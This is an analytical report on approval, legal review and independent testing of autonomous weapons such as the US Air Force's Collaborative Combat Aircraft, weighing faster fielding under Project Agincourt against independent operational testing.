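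Gallego (2026), a US senator, doubted that 90 days was long enough for adequate analysis. In a letter to the department that month, he asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He also warned that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace after an incident, and that this might give an adversary a reason to provoke one. The House's draft defence bill would also require the department to update the directive. The Senate's draft went further, though the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes its passage into law as uncertain.

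Others want new definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive's definition should explicitly include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. If a program aboard a radar aircraft assigned targets to six CCAs, each jet would fire only at its assigned target, but no person would have selected any of those targets. Someone who examined the jets one at a time might call each one semi-autonomous, but CSIS's definition would clearly cover the program. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also argues for updating the definitions.

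American targeting doctrine of April 2026 makes this question more pressing because it anticipates AI initiating actions while a person monitors it. The directive adds little when the action is moving a sensor, but a person who only monitors an attack initiated by AI is supervising an autonomous weapon system, and the doctrine does not exempt that system from senior review.

### Legal reviews

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a separate legal review. Under Article 36, countries that have joined the treaty must determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty begins when a country studies or develops the weapon, so a lawyer should be involved well before any live-weapons trial.

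Britain and Australia are parties to the treaty, but the United States and Turkey are not. The United States has still reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon system that requires senior review needs a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding. The services must also review the legality of buying or modifying any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system.

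British military lawyers review a weapon at several points during its procurement. They consider whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. The Ministry of Defence does not normally publish the results. Its policy on AI in weapons calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as open to interpretation as the American standard.

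The two countries therefore ask much the same legal questions, but under different obligations. An American government could change its review policy, while Britain would have to withdraw from the treaty or breach it. Britain also requires a safety case, under JSP 936 and the aviation rules, that is separate from the legal review, since a lawful weapon can still be unsafe.

Lawyers reviewing an AIM-120 on a CCA already know the missile well, so the new question is how the aircraft selects and attacks a target. They can answer it only with test evidence. If the aircraft's neural network confuses airliners with bombers in haze, a legal review that assumed reliable identification would be wrong. Retraining the network could also make an earlier review out of date, even if the missile hasn't changed.

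### The argument for speed

The memorandum and later American policy favour faster approval. The case for it can be set out as follows:

1. Rivals are developing autonomous weapons, so delay leaves a country's forces at a disadvantage.
2. The loss of an uncrewed aircraft does not kill a pilot, so a programme can accept more failures.
3. Operators find faults that test specialists miss.
4. An air force should therefore field the aircraft early and correct it in use.

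Rivals are advancing, but the evidence is less clear than advocates suggest. CSIS argues that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. Yet the same paper reports that nobody has fielded true autonomy from launch to strike, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. The V2U is expendable, so its success would reveal little about whether a reusable jet that carries air-to-air missiles beside a crewed fighter is ready. CSIS also recommends experimenting in training and exercises, in "environments the United States controls", with systematic evaluation. This supports starting tests sooner but gives little reason to skip them.

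Having no pilot on board reduces the risk that a crash will hurt someone. The YFQ-42A crash, for example, hurt nobody. But a CCA's missile is as dangerous to other people as one from a crewed jet, and a CCA usually flies near a crewed fighter. The absence of a pilot supports taking more risk with the aircraft over empty ground, before anyone attaches a live weapon.

The strongest argument for approving operational trials is that operators can find faults. CSIS traces Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, to a digital map that volunteers made in 2016 for soldiers who needed to see what was in front of them. It grew as users asked for more. Flying more often also reveals more faults. If a fault appears once in 200 flights, a trial of 60 flights has only a 26% chance of revealing it, while a force that makes 200 flights a week will see it about once a week.

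That arithmetic is alarming if the fault could send a missile at the wrong aircraft. Early use by operators is therefore most valuable when a fault would have small consequences, as in an exercise with inert missiles. People also learn little from early use unless somebody records what happened, and an aircraft that disappears behind enemy lines may leave no data showing why.

Project Agincourt puts even more emphasis on speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched it on 30 September 2026 to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command. In his speech announcing the project, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial capability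 by 1 October 2027.

The project is to develop a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Its leaders wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Competitions and exercises can be good tests. But combat use counts as fielding under the 2023 directive, so an autonomous weapon would need both senior reviews, or a waiver, before it could be judged on its combat performance. It is unclear how much the project will affect CCA, since the individual services still do most of the buying.

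A separate memorandum on counter-drone weapons, signed two days before the speech, shows how faster approval might work. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum does not cover CCA, but under similar rules, the need for a new safety review after retraining a network could depend on whether retraining counted as a material change. Retraining should count as one until tests show that the network still behaves safely.

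### The argument for independent testing

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Developers and programme offices benefit when a system passes.
2. Faults cost more to fix when testers find them late.
3. Fielded weapons endanger bystanders and allies.
4. People with no stake in the result should therefore test a weapon before anyone fields it.

Congress evidently accepts that developers' interests can affect testing. For major programmes, US law generally bars a contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of their own system, unless they would also help to run it in combat. Wanting a system to succeed can influence which scenarios even an honest developer chooses and which odd results it explains away. Independent testers have their own bias towards caution, because critics will blame them more readily for missing a fault than for causing a month's delay. They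 also need the developer's help, because an outsider who sees only the finished aircraft may not know where to look for faults. The 2024 manual therefore directs programmes to give testers access to training data and models.

The cost of finding a fault late depends on the kind of fault. Suppose a factory delivers four jets a month and a structural fix costs $500,000 for each finished aircraft. If the weakness is found a year later, 48 more jets need the fix, which adds $24 million. A software fix can be installed on every aircraft for very little money, although the team still has to test it. The F-35 is the usual example of faults found late. Repairs to jets built before testing had finished cost more than $1 billion by official estimates, and in 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice".

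The Air Force took a similar risk with CCA when it awarded production contracts for both types in June 2026, before either had fired a missile. If the YFQ-42A had then proved unable to release a missile safely from its bay, the structure and doors of aircraft already in production might have needed changes. The aircraft's successful shot in November makes such changes less likely, but one release cannot rule them out. The risk is more reasonable for the mission autonomy, because the Air Force can replace that software without rebuilding the jet.

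A system can also kill allies, even after passing its tests. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was already in service, and its crew followed their training. Independent testing reduces this risk most if it covers the operators and the crowded conditions in which they will work. A trial in which all but one of the aircraft were known to be friendly would not have exposed the Patriot's problem.

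In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The services' own test agencies still run the trials, but the cut weakened the office that approves major test plans and can compare results across the services. That office also wrote the 2024 manual. The cut came less than six months after the manual took effect and made the office's promised procedures for reinforcement learning harder to deliver.

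Testing could become even less independent if Congress adopts a Senate proposal for a robotic and autonomous systems command. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the command would have its own budget and operational test authority. A commander who had chosen a weapon, paid for it and promised it by a certain date would then be judging the results of their own decisions. Operators are useful testers because they depend on the weapon working, but an outside office should at least choose some of the test scenarios, hold the secret data and publish its disagreements where classification allows.

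The CCA production contracts do not require the Air Force to arm the new jets immediately. Squadrons can fly them with inert missiles and report faults while independent testers examine target identification, performance under jamming and the weapons-release controls. If the testers find a serious problem, the service will have paid for some aircraft it cannot yet use in combat, which is a much smaller loss than a missile fired at an ally.
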